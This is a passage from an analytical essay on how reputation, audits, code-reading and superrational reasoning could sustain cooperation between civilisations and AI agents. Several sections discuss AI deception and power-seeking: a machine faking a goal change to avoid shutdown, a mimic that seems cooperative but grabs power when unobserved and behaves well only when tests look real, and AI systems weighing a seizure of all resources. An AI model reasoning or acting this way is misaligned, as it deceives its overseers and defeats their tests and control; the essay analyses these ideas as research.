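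The contents of the record also matter. With the payoffs used here, a list of the partner's own past acts isn't enough. Defecting against a cooperator gains a player 2 points, so a clean record has to be worth at least 2 points in the future to deter it. But a player who values its record that much will also cooperate with a known defector, since that loses it only 1 point. Known defectors then go unpunished. According to Wolitzky's survey, the only strict equilibrium here, meaning one in which any player would lose by changing its behaviour, is for everyone always to defect.

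One solution is for the record to also show how the partner's earlier partners behaved, so that readers can tell a justified defection from an unprovoked one. Another is for players to punish by refusing to deal at all. Nobody would do this to a cooperator for profit, so readers don't need to know the reason. The second solution seems better suited to distant civilisations, which can easily ignore someone but would struggle to work out who wronged whom.

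Agents may also judge conduct towards outsiders by a looser standard. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) simulated 45 majority and 5 minority agents that learned by trial and error. When all of them judged every interaction by a strict norm, under which it is good to help good agents and refuse to help bad ones, they learned to cooperate and both groups benefited. When they applied that norm only within groups and a simpler one between groups, often only the majority benefited. A reputation system could therefore benefit its main members but not a newcomer like Earth.

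### What conflict costs without a punisher

A defector can lose a great deal even if nobody sets out to punish it. *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, by Posner and Rasmusen, distinguishes sanctions that are automatic from those that work through information, guilt, shame, or punishment that one or several parties carry out at a loss to themselves. Guilt and shame may be peculiar to social animals like humans. Automatic and informational sanctions are more promising with aliens because nobody has to sacrifice anything to impose them. A civilisation that steals has to guard what it stole, and anyone who learns about the theft will expect further theft and will trade with others instead.

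These losses make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose that weapons and guards reduce the payoff from mutual defection from 1 to −3, and that giving in to a defector is even worse. The threshold for δ then falls from 0.5 to 2/8, or 0.25. With a delay of 1,000 years, the highest discount rate at which cooperation can be sustained doubles to about 0.14 per cent a year. But if giving in is less harmful than fighting, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and a cheat may doubt that its victim will ever fight back.

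Victims can also form coalitions. The essay *Defect or Cooperate* describes ten equally strong AI systems with conflicting goals, any of which might try to seize everything. A system that tries and fails loses everything. If no attempt succeeds, each cooperating system ends up with a tenth of the total. If the other nine stop a defector 99 per cent of the time, cooperating brings an expected 9.9 per cent of the total and defecting brings 1 per cent. If they stop it 90 per cent of the time, the figures are 9 and 10 per cent, so defecting is slightly better. The two options are equal when a defector's chance of success is 1 in 11.

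By the same arithmetic, among a hundred equal parties a grab is worth attempting if it has more than about a 1 per cent chance of success, because each party has little to lose compared with what it could gain. So a larger coalition has to be more reliable, and distance makes that harder. Forethought adds that parties in nearby galaxies would probably rather strengthen their own defences and leave punishment, which takes a lot of resources, to someone else. But if defence is much easier than attack, as it may be in space, a grab will usually fail even without a coalition.

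### A history that others can read later

The futurist Adam Ford extends the idea beyond an agent's next partner, arguing that others could audit an advanced civilisation's history long after the events. The light from a destroyed planet keeps travelling outwards, and nobody can overtake it. Ruins, altered orbits, archives and survivors may also last a long time. An agent can't know what instruments a much later civilisation will have, so it can't be sure that a secret act will stay secret.

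This leads to the same kind of test as Critch's reasons did, with a threatened loss in place of a hoped-for partner. If *q* is the chance that someone reads the record and responds to it, *L* the loss this would bring, and *G* the gain from breaking the norm, a self-interested agent should keep the norm when

*q* × *L* > *G*.

If an agent would gain 1 unit by cheating and lose 1,000 if exposed, it should refrain when *q*, the probability of exposure, is above 0.1 per cent. The loss, *L*, is how much worse the reader would treat a cheat than an honest agent. A reader who attacks everyone, or forgives everyone, therefore gives the agent no reason to be honest. *L* is also small for a civilisation with many thefts already on its record, because one more would barely change how the reader treats it.

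Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, studied a very similar comparison. In their model, others always see public acts but see private ones only with probability *q*. "Hypocrites" cooperate in public and defect in private. A private defection saves the agent *c*, but with probability *q* it brings a bad reputation, which loses the agent *b* per round until others see it do something good. If others see a share *s* of all acts, public and private, this takes 1/*s* rounds on average. Honesty is therefore the better strategy when *qb*/*s* is greater than *c*.

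For example, if half of all acts are public and others see a tenth of the private ones, *s* is 55 per cent, and honesty is advantageous once *b* is more than 5.5 times *c*. The older condition, which treats the same 10 per cent as the chance of remembering a reputation, would require *b* to be more than 10 times *c*. Honesty is easier to sustain here because a bad reputation is hard to lose when few others are watching. If a civilisation were caught stealing once and then not observed again for a million years, others would regard it as a thief for all that time.

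The long delay weakens the reason to cooperate. Suppose that the agent halves the weight it gives a loss for every 50 million years of delay, and that the audit of its record will come in 500 million years. After ten halvings, the loss of 1,000 units counts for slightly less than 1. The agent should then take its gain of 1 unit even if it is certain that the audit will come.

### Erased and faked records

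Cheats have a reason to tamper with the evidence. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, analysed communities whose members can delete items from their own records, as some restaurants do when they pay customers to remove bad reviews. Members who live long enough then almost never cooperate. Since a member can always delete the latest item, its prospects never get worse, and once its record is as good as it can be, it has no reason to cooperate again. With the payoffs used here, Pei finds that some cooperation can survive if lifespans are neither very short nor very long, but this offers little reassurance about civilisations that hope to last for millions of years.

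The result in Pei's model depends on readers not knowing how many times a player has acted, so that a missing item doesn't look suspicious. A reader who could work out a civilisation's age and size would know roughly how much history to expect, and could treat a gap as a sign of guilt. A civilisation also can't delete light that has already left it, though that light may show very little. Forethought points out that, from far away, a computer serving one purpose probably looks much like a computer serving another, which means many broken promises would leave no visible trace.

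A cheat could also start again under a new name, perhaps by sending out a colony and denying any connection with it. Online markets have the same problem. Wolitzky describes a remedy in which newcomers have to cooperate for a while even though established members sometimes take advantage of them. This makes cheating and rejoining less attractive, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

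*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives when cooperation is stable if reputation records are unreliable. In the simplest case, a good reputation is worth one extra benefit *b*, cooperating means giving up *c*, and observers assign the wrong reputation with probability *μ*. Cooperation is then stable only if (1 − 2*μ*)*b* > *c*. If *b* is five times *c*, observers must be wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. If they are wrong half the time, reputations contain no information and cooperation is no longer worthwhile.

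Forgery should do less damage than random error, because only cheats need it. If a fraction *f* of defections pass as cooperation and observers read honest acts correctly, the condition becomes (1 − *f*)*b* > *c*. In the same example, it would still hold if forgers could succeed almost 80 per cent of the time. This assumes that nobody fakes evidence against the innocent. Groups may also keep believing false accusations. *Social Memory Evidence and Conflict* presents a model in which mistaken collective memories persist despite physical evidence and prolong destructive conflicts. An honest civilisation that expects to be misjudged in this way has less reason to stay honest.

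### Striking first

More alarmingly, the other party might attack before checking anyone's record. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, civilisations want above all to survive, and they grow exponentially in a galaxy with limited resources. Each therefore has reason to destroy any other it discovers before the other can do the same. *Alien Axiology*, an essay that argues against this picture, takes the result to be a galaxy-wide war.

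Whether this follows depends on how likely the other side is to strike and how likely a strike is to succeed. Suppose survival is worth 100 to a civilisation and peace would add 20 through trade. A first strike uses up resources worth 5, and one strike in ten fails and provokes a fatal reply. Striking is then worth 90 − 5 = 85. If the other side will strike with probability *a*, waiting is worth (1 − *a*) × 120, which is better if *a* is below about 29 per cent. But the other side is making the same calculation. If each fears that the other is close to the limit, both have reason to strike, even though both would have preferred peace. If half of all strikes fail, the limit rises to about 62 per cent, so peace is much easier to keep when strikes are less reliable.

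*Alien Axiology* replies that a civilisation that destroys weaker ones invites a still stronger one to do the same to it. This argument works only if the stronger civilisation learns what happened and treats aggressors worse than others. If it destroys everyone it meets, or spares everyone, restraint does not make a civilisation any safer from it. The argument therefore depends on the same readable record as the audit argument. Whether a very powerful agent has anything to fear from weak ones is a separate problem, discussed later. The essay also notes that the novel ends in forced cooperation, with each side able to destroy the other.

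The time a strike takes is probably a better reason for doubt. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its weapon needs at least another century to arrive. By then the target may have settled several other systems, and the survivors will know they have an enemy.

### The last encounter

An agent with no later dealings to protect has no reputational reason to behave well. If two players know they will play exactly ten rounds, both should defect in the tenth. Since nothing they do in the ninth can change that, they should defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first.

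The argument works only if the players know when their dealings will end. If each round leads to another with a probability of at least 50 per cent, players who aren't otherwise impatient meet the threshold of 0.5. An agent can also have very few dealings and still care about its record. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), each agent has one interaction when young and one when old, and the second partner sees a one-bit record. Even that record can give the young a reason to be honest. The old have no later partner, so they need some other motive. A civilisation in its last years is in the same position, unless it cares about descendants who will inherit its reputation.

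### How long until anyone meets

All of this matters more if contact is likely and not too far off. The best-known estimate is in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which models "grabby" civilisations. These expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop where they meet one another.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues assume that life must pass several very unlikely "hard steps" to reach an advanced stage, and the first parameter is the number of these steps, *n*. Doubling the time available multiplies the chance of success by 2 to the power *n*, or 64 for their middle value of 6. Most advanced life should then appear long after today, on planets around long-lived stars, which makes humans look strangely early. They explain this by proposing that grabby civilisations will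 soon fill the universe, so anyone who arises in an empty region has to do so early. They use the date of humanity's appearance to estimate the second parameter, how often grabby civilisations arise. The third is how fast these civilisations expand, which must be a large fraction of the speed of light, since otherwise astronomers would probably have seen them.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. An agent would give a loss 200 million years away at least half the weight of a present loss only if its yearly discount rate were below about 3.5 parts in a billion.

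Quiet civilisations, which don't expand or don't last, could be much nearer. But if they are common, hardly any of them can become grabby, or the sky would look different. Hanson and colleagues estimate that we can expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in this galaxy only if the chance of a quiet civilisation becoming grabby is below about 1 in 10,000. So if humanity has had neighbours, it probably has a poor chance of expanding far enough to meet the grabby ones.

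Other researchers dispute the inputs. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) puts the average arrival date for intelligent life between 14.9 and 17.1 billion years after the Big Bang, depending on the model and ignoring the effect of expanding civilisations. On these estimates, humanity's date of about 13.75 billion years is only slightly early and needs little explanation. Hanson and colleagues criticise other calculations of this kind because nearly all of them leave out the hard steps.

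*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) revises the assumption that expansion is visible. An infrared survey found no obvious case of a galaxy where a civilisation had turned most of the starlight into waste heat, which suggests that loud civilisations on that scale are rare or absent. Quiet ones could still be spreading. If so, the empty sky would be much weaker evidence of how fast they travel or how near they are, and an agent would have more reason to think that someone might read its record soon.

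Even civilisations that meet late would probably interact again. Two civilisations that stop at a common border remain neighbours, and settlements five light years apart on either side of it could respond to a defection within about ten years. At that distance, cooperation can remain stable at a discount rate of more than 6 per cent a year.

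## The value of being recognisable as a cooperator

Two agents that meet only once can't punish each other later, but each may still be able to tell what kind of agent the other is. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that this can make honesty advantageous even with a partner one will never see again.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, Row's act doesn't change what Column does, so Row always scores more by defecting. But Row's disposition, or how Row is inclined to treat different kinds of partner, exists before the game begins. If Column can detect that disposition, it may affect whether Column cooperates, or is willing to deal with Row at all. A disposition to cooperate can therefore leave Row better off, even though each cooperative act, taken alone, earns less than defecting would.

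Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever brings it the most, given what its partner will do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even when cheating would pay, and defects against the rest. Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constrained maximisers get 3 from each other and 1 from straightforward maximisers, who get 1 from everyone. A straightforward maximiser never gets the 5 for cheating a cooperator, because nobody who can see its disposition will cooperate with it. As Esmaeili explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (2021), the argument for cheating fails here because it depends on a cheat being able to meet cooperators who don't know its disposition.

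### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier's more realistic case has "translucent" agents, whose dispositions others can judge with better than guesswork but without certainty. He sets the payoff for cheating a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for being cheated at 0. Mutual cooperation brings *u″* and mutual defection brings *u′*, with *u″* the larger. He then needs three probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
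- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise it while being recognised itself, and so be exploited.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Either kind of agent gets *u′* if nothing special happens. A constrained maximiser gains *u″* − *u′* when it meets its own kind and they recognise each other, which has probability *rp*. It loses *u′* when a cheat exploits it, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Its expected payoff is

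*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − *u′* whenever it exploits someone, which has probability *rq*, so it expects

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

Cancelling *u′*, moving the terms with *q* to one side and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) shows that constraint pays when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

If *u″* is 2/3, *u′* is 1/3 and *r* is 1/2, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to fall for a cheat. The 2 is the ratio of the gain from cheating to the gain from cooperating. The 1 depends on how many cheats a constrained maximiser meets for every good partner, and it grows quickly when good partners are rare.

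The payoffs used in earlier sections fit the same scale after dividing by 5, which makes *u″* 0.6 and *u′* 0.2.

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed | Highest *q* allowed if *p* is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 49% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 1.9% |

Nobody knows *r* for civilisations, so we can't tell which row applies. If one in a hundred civilisations is constrained, a newcomer should join them only if it can spot cheats almost perfectly.

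The condition also treats *r* as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are choosing their dispositions too, *r* depends on what they choose. When *p*/*q* is 4, constraint is the better choice with these payoffs only if more than 20 per cent of the population is already constrained. A population of cheats who could all recognise honesty might stay that way, because no one would gain by being among the first to become honest.

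Gauthier thinks agents should try to improve *p* and *q* instead of treating them as fixed. An agent that never learns to detect insincerity may do worse by constraining itself, but on his view its mistake was failing to learn. He also warns that if an agent is known to accept anything better than mutual defection, others will offer it barely more than that, so he reserves constraint for arrangements that are nearly fair. Between civilisations, this requires at least a rough shared idea of what is fair.

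### Keeping faith when the moment comes

Even if an agent benefits from having a cooperative disposition, it would still gain 2 extra points by cheating when its partner is going to cooperate anyway. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sets out Gauthier's claim that it is rational to acquire the disposition, because it brings the highest utility practically attainable, and then rational to act on it towards similar agents. Someone could accept that acquiring the disposition is rational but deny that acting on it is.

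Of the three decision theories introduced earlier, only functional decision theory can give Gauthier the result he wants. Suppose the partner moves first and the agent sees that it has cooperated. A causal decision theorist defects, since its act can't change what the partner did. An evidential decision theorist also defects, even if it would have cooperated with an exact copy, because its own choice is no longer evidence about the partner's. A partner that foresees this won't cooperate. An agent that follows functional decision theory can cooperate if the partner acted on an accurate forecast of it, because the forecast depended on the procedure the agent is now using.

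An agent that can rewrite itself can also earn trust by changing its goals. Suppose a machine cares only about making paperclips and depends on people who could switch it off. They have little reason to believe its promise to look after them, since it would break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. But if it changes its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and they can see that it has, they may leave it running. It may then make more paperclips than it otherwise would have, so the change makes sense even by its original goal.

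Changing its goals in this way makes sense for an agent only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals. If a fake change would fool them, the agent serves its old goal better by faking. It also matters which defections the agent comes to mind. An agent that minds each of its own defections as much as losing 3 points cooperates with everyone, as shown earlier, so defectors can exploit it. An agent that minds only defecting against a cooperator values that act at 2 instead of 5, so it prefers the 3 from cooperating, but it still defects against defectors. Because it now wants to cooperate with cooperators, there is no longer a gap between having that disposition and acting on it.

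An agent far stronger than everyone around it gains little from changing its goals to win allies. Among many evenly matched rivals, each might give up more and more of its original goals to win allies, until they all want nearly the same things. An agent whose goals others can read is also easier to extort. A rival could threaten to destroy what the agent values unless it adopts new goals, so the agent may first want to make itself visibly unwilling to give in. Partners would also have to rule out a hidden mechanism that restores the old goals later.

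### Emotions as evidence

People can't publish their goals, but they unintentionally reveal some information about them. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), argued that emotions such as guilt help solve the problem of commitment. Guilt makes cheating unpleasant even when nobody will find out, so people who feel it keep promises that a purely self-interested person would break. On its own, guilt would put them at a disadvantage, but it benefits them if others can tell who feels it. Frank thought others can to some extent, because few people can blush or produce the small facial movements of real distress at will.

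He didn't expect honesty to take over completely. Checking people takes effort, and when nearly everyone is honest it hardly seems worth it. Cheats then do well and multiply until people start checking again, so the population settles at a mixture of honest people and cheats. In Gauthier's terms, *q* depends on *r*, because constrained maximisers check less carefully when there are more of them.

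In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a similar idea to explain why people often cooperate in one-off experiments. A player who is thinking of defecting may believe that the other player will sense their guilt. In the paper's 2014 version, a player believes that the other will detect a switch to defection with probability α and respond to it. If the other player would otherwise cooperate and responds by defecting, switching brings an expected 5(1 − α) + α points, which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation once α is above 50 per cent. If the other player was only 80 per cent likely to cooperate, α has to be above about 56 per cent for switching to be worse than cooperating.

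None of this carries over easily to other species. A blush is good evidence among humans because of how human bodies work, but a being that designed its own face could make it show anything. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, human honour is an evolutionary shortcut, because a general distaste for lying was easier to evolve than a tendency to keep promises only when long-term reputation was at stake. They see little reason to expect a mind with a different origin to develop the same distaste.

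### Agents that can read each other's code

The problem is cleaner for computer programs, because one program can read another. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

One program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 points each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1 point, because CliqueBot defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, without reputation.

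CliqueBot wouldn't help strangers cooperate, however. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that two copies will defect against each other if one contains an extra, irrelevant comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Civilisations with no shared history would almost certainly write different programs.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which judges another program by its behaviour rather than the exact text of its code. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

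Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This result is much less obvious, because each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first, so one might expect both to fail. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen asked about this case all got it wrong at first, as did he.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result from 1955 about systems that can reason about their own proofs. Write □X for "X has a proof". If such a system can prove □X → X, meaning "if X has a proof, then X is true", then it can also prove X. Let A be the statement that one FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the other does. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows:

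1. □A → B and □B → A. This is just how the programs work, since each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Neither program has to trust the other without proof, because both find a proof that they will both cooperate, and finding it makes them cooperate. Showing that this is an equilibrium also requires checking that no player gains by switching programs, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) does in a separate step. If a player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, FairBot can't prove that the program will cooperate, so it defects too and the player gets 1 instead of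 3.

Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that FairBots still cooperate if the limit is large enough. His result also covers pairs of quite different programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will.

### A shorter route to the same result

James Payor later found a lemma that gives group cooperation without Löb's theorem. Let E be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E, that is, if it can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would be enough to bring it about. The argument then runs:

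1. E → (□E → E). If E is true, it is true whatever else holds.
2. □E → □(□E → E). Since line 1 has a proof, anyone with a proof of E can extend it into a proof of □E → E.
3. □(□E → E) → E. This is how the members work, since they all cooperate if they find that proof.
4. □E → E. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□E → E). Line 4 has just been proved, so it has a proof.
6. E. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

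The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to its own provability. Payor's lemma needs only two ordinary facts about proofs: whatever has been proved is provable, and proofs can be chained together. The lemma also fits how people sometimes describe joining a group effort, where each is ready to take part once it's clear that general readiness would be enough. The members still have to be able to inspect one another, because otherwise they would have no grounds for line 3.

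### What the machine-checked results add

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also settles an open question about two programs with opposite defaults. DupocBot, which is FairBot with a limit on proof length, defects unless it can prove that the other program cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. When they play each other, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

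The proof uses symmetry. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. So an agent that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect loses to one that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate, even though the second agent is not designed specifically to exploit others.

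Duclaux and colleagues then let eight programs compete in populations where the more successful ones became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every population they simulated ended in full cooperation. Both players used DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appeared in all of them. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation. So besides sustaining cooperation, code-reading can help a population reach it, at least when the population starts with a suitable mix of programs.

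Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. Two programs that do this would normally never stop, because each would simulate the other simulating it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a remedy in which each program acts without simulating with some small probability ε. Suppose a program cooperates in those cases and otherwise copies its simulated opponent's move. When ε is small, an opponent that always defects averages 1 + 4ε points, far below the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The chain of simulations ends after 1/ε levels on average, or 100 levels if ε is 1 per cent.

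### The mimic

It seems better for an agent to look like a cooperator and cheat when it's safe. Steven Byrnes argued in a comment on Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) that if a reputation for following norms is useful, an agent that cares only about results can maintain one too, and can also grab power ruthlessly whenever it can get away with it. Byrnes allowed an exception for AIs that can read each other's source code, but wasn't sure this is feasible in practice.

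A perfect mimic fools constrained maximisers as often as they recognise one another, so *q* equals *p* and *p*/*q* is 1. The ratio required by Gauthier's condition is always above 1, because cheating a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one. Constrained maximisers therefore do worse than perfect mimics, whatever the payoffs and however common constrained maximisers are. With the payoffs used here, if half the population is constrained and genuine cooperators recognise each other 90 per cent of the time, constrained maximisers do better only if mimics succeed less than 36 per cent of the time. If only a tenth is constrained, the limit falls to about 14 per cent.

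Mimicry may also use up resources, as Frank's argument suggests. With half the population constrained and *p* and *q* both at 90 per cent, a constrained maximiser averages 1.45 points per encounter and a mimic averages 2.8. The disguise would have to use up more than 1.35 points per encounter to make honesty the better choice. It might use up nearly that much in some cases for humans who find lying stressful, but it's hard to see why it would for a mind built for deception.

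Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of the objection. Suppose each player could replace any program it submits with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. Then the only outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither player randomises between programs, are the ordinary equilibria of the underlying game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Partial information helps only if it reveals something about what the other player will do. In the paper's experiments, cooperation generally rose as programs had more information about each other.

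The example of black-box testing resembles the earlier case of hypocrites who cooperate only in public. Tests deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them apart from real interactions.

A mimic that cheats only those who seem unable to detect it is harder to deal with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare trusting an AI's promises to buying a used car. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell whether it works should buy only if the chance that it does is above 80 per cent, so dishonest sellers can ruin the market for honest ones. But they think a realistic seller would be honest with mechanics and cheat anyone who looks gullible. They doubt that humans could tell how an AI would think after growing into a superintelligence, so in this analogy humanity is a gullible buyer.

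A mechanic has no self-interested reason to avoid this seller. If the seller can tell who is a mechanic, he also earns more than an honest seller would. Barasz and colleagues in effect recommend something similar. They consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, since it would gain more by defecting. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators.

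Being recognisable as a cooperator therefore gives an agent a reason to cooperate with those who can read its intentions, but not with everyone. It would protect agents who can't read intentions only if those who can also refused to deal with anyone who cheats them. Such a rule is possible, but nothing in the prisoner's dilemma makes it profitable. Whether powerful agents have other reasons to trade with weak ones is a separate question, discussed later.

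### Reading an alien mind

Proof-based cooperation requires less common ground than one might expect. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate using different proof systems. It is enough that both systems can prove everything in some shared core, that Löb-style reasoning is valid in the core, and that the core can establish this. The systems can meet these conditions even if they contradict each other elsewhere. Two civilisations that have discovered arithmetic might plausibly share such a core.

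Distant agents would also have to agree on what counts as cooperating. In the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, "cooperate" and "defect" are just two labels, with no reference to payoffs. A proof that an alien program will output "cooperate" is reassuring only to someone who knows what the alien will then do and whether they would welcome it. This brings back the problem of finding a norm, which Critch's argument about what any civilisation could work out was meant to solve.

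The search may also be impractically long. To show that FairBots cooperate, Critch asks the reader to imagine a limit as large as 10^100 characters. Duclaux and colleagues prove theorems about what their programs do because running the searches would take too long. A mind is also likely to be far messier than a ten-line program. And some useful facts are especially hard to prove. If an alien cooperates only because it searched for evidence of bad intentions and found none, a partner has to prove that the search failed, and this proof may be longer than the search. Duclaux and colleagues trace several unresolved pairings to an open problem of this kind.

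Byrnes raised the more practical question of how an AI can prove to another that the source code it sends is the code it really runs. Carl Shulman replied that the two could openly build a third AI to carry out their agreement, and take turns handing over their resources to it a little at a time. Neither would then have to trust the code the other sent, since both would have watched the third AI being built. The third AI could also examine each side's secrets and confirm their claims without passing the secrets on.

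This is a good answer for agents in the same place, but distant agents can't watch the same machine being built, and paying in turns would run into the delays described earlier. Sending code has a similar problem, even if the code is genuine. Code sent across 500 light years describes the sender as it was 500 years before the receiver reads it, and the sender may have rewritten itself by the time a reply arrives. The receiver would also need a proof that every later version of the sender will keep the agreement. Agents that never exchange code would have to reason about each other from general principles, which Critch later proposed as a route to norms between them.

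## Superrational cooperation with agents who will never meet

Superrational cooperation relies only on the tendency of agents who reason alike to reach the same answer. An agent's own decision to cooperate is therefore evidence about what the others are doing, even if nobody observes or records the decision and the agents never meet. Reputation, retaliation and code-reading, by contrast, all require information to pass between agents, though it may take millions of years to arrive.

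### A letter to twenty friends

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes a prisoner's dilemma that he sent to twenty friends by letter in 1983. Each had to choose whether to cooperate or defect without consulting anyone, and that one choice applied in their games with all 19 other players. Each game paid a player $5, $3, $1 or $0, so each player would get $57 in total if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would get $95.

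Hofstadter hoped that all the players would cooperate. They faced the same problem and were supposed to solve it by reasoning alone. If reasoning leads to an answer at all, he argued, it leads every player to the same one, so the only possible results are $57 each and $19 each, and any player should prefer $57. He compared the players to two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, though neither affects the other. If one first writes 49 and then finds her mistake, she revises her belief about the other child's answer without changing that answer. Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, and rely on one another to rely on this.

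Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter complained that even the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to be recorded as a defector in an international magazine. Scott Buresh came closest to the intended argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected, because defecting would earn him about three times as much against that many cooperators. In Hofstadter's view, Buresh had used his own thinking to predict the others' choices and then treated his final choice as unrelated to theirs.

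Whether Buresh made a mistake depends on how many other players reasoned as he did. Suppose *k* of the other 19 players will choose whatever he chooses, *m* will cooperate regardless, and the rest will defect regardless. Cooperating earns him 3(*k* + *m*) dollars and defecting earns 5*m* + (19 − *m*), so cooperating is better only if 3*k* > 19 + *m*. If six players cooperate regardless, he needs at least nine who reason as he does. The replies that Hofstadter quotes give little sign that there were so many, so defecting was probably the right choice for Buresh even on superrational grounds.

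Similar thinking can also undermine cooperation. Hofstadter describes a game where each of twenty people can push a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too, which is more reason to waver, and so on until everyone pushes. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks clever players may be more prone to it than slow ones.

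### How alike the agents must be

For an evidential decision theorist with one partner, the earlier threshold of 5/7 is a special case of a more general condition. Let *a* be the chance that the partner cooperates if the agent does, and *b* the chance that the partner cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 3*a*, and defecting is worth 5*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 4*b*. The agent should therefore cooperate when

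3*a* > 1 + 4*b*.

The threshold of 5/7 assumes that the partner's choice is equally likely to match the agent's whether the agent cooperates or defects, but *a* and *b* needn't be symmetrical. If a partner would cooperate 30 per cent of the time with an agent that defects, as Hofstadter's friends did on average, the agent does better by cooperating only if this raises the partner's chance of cooperating to more than 73 per cent.

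Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, accepts that people on Earth rarely meet the conditions for superrationality, partly because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He argues that superrationality still matters because a weak correlation with a very large number of agents can give as strong a reason to cooperate as a strong correlation with one.

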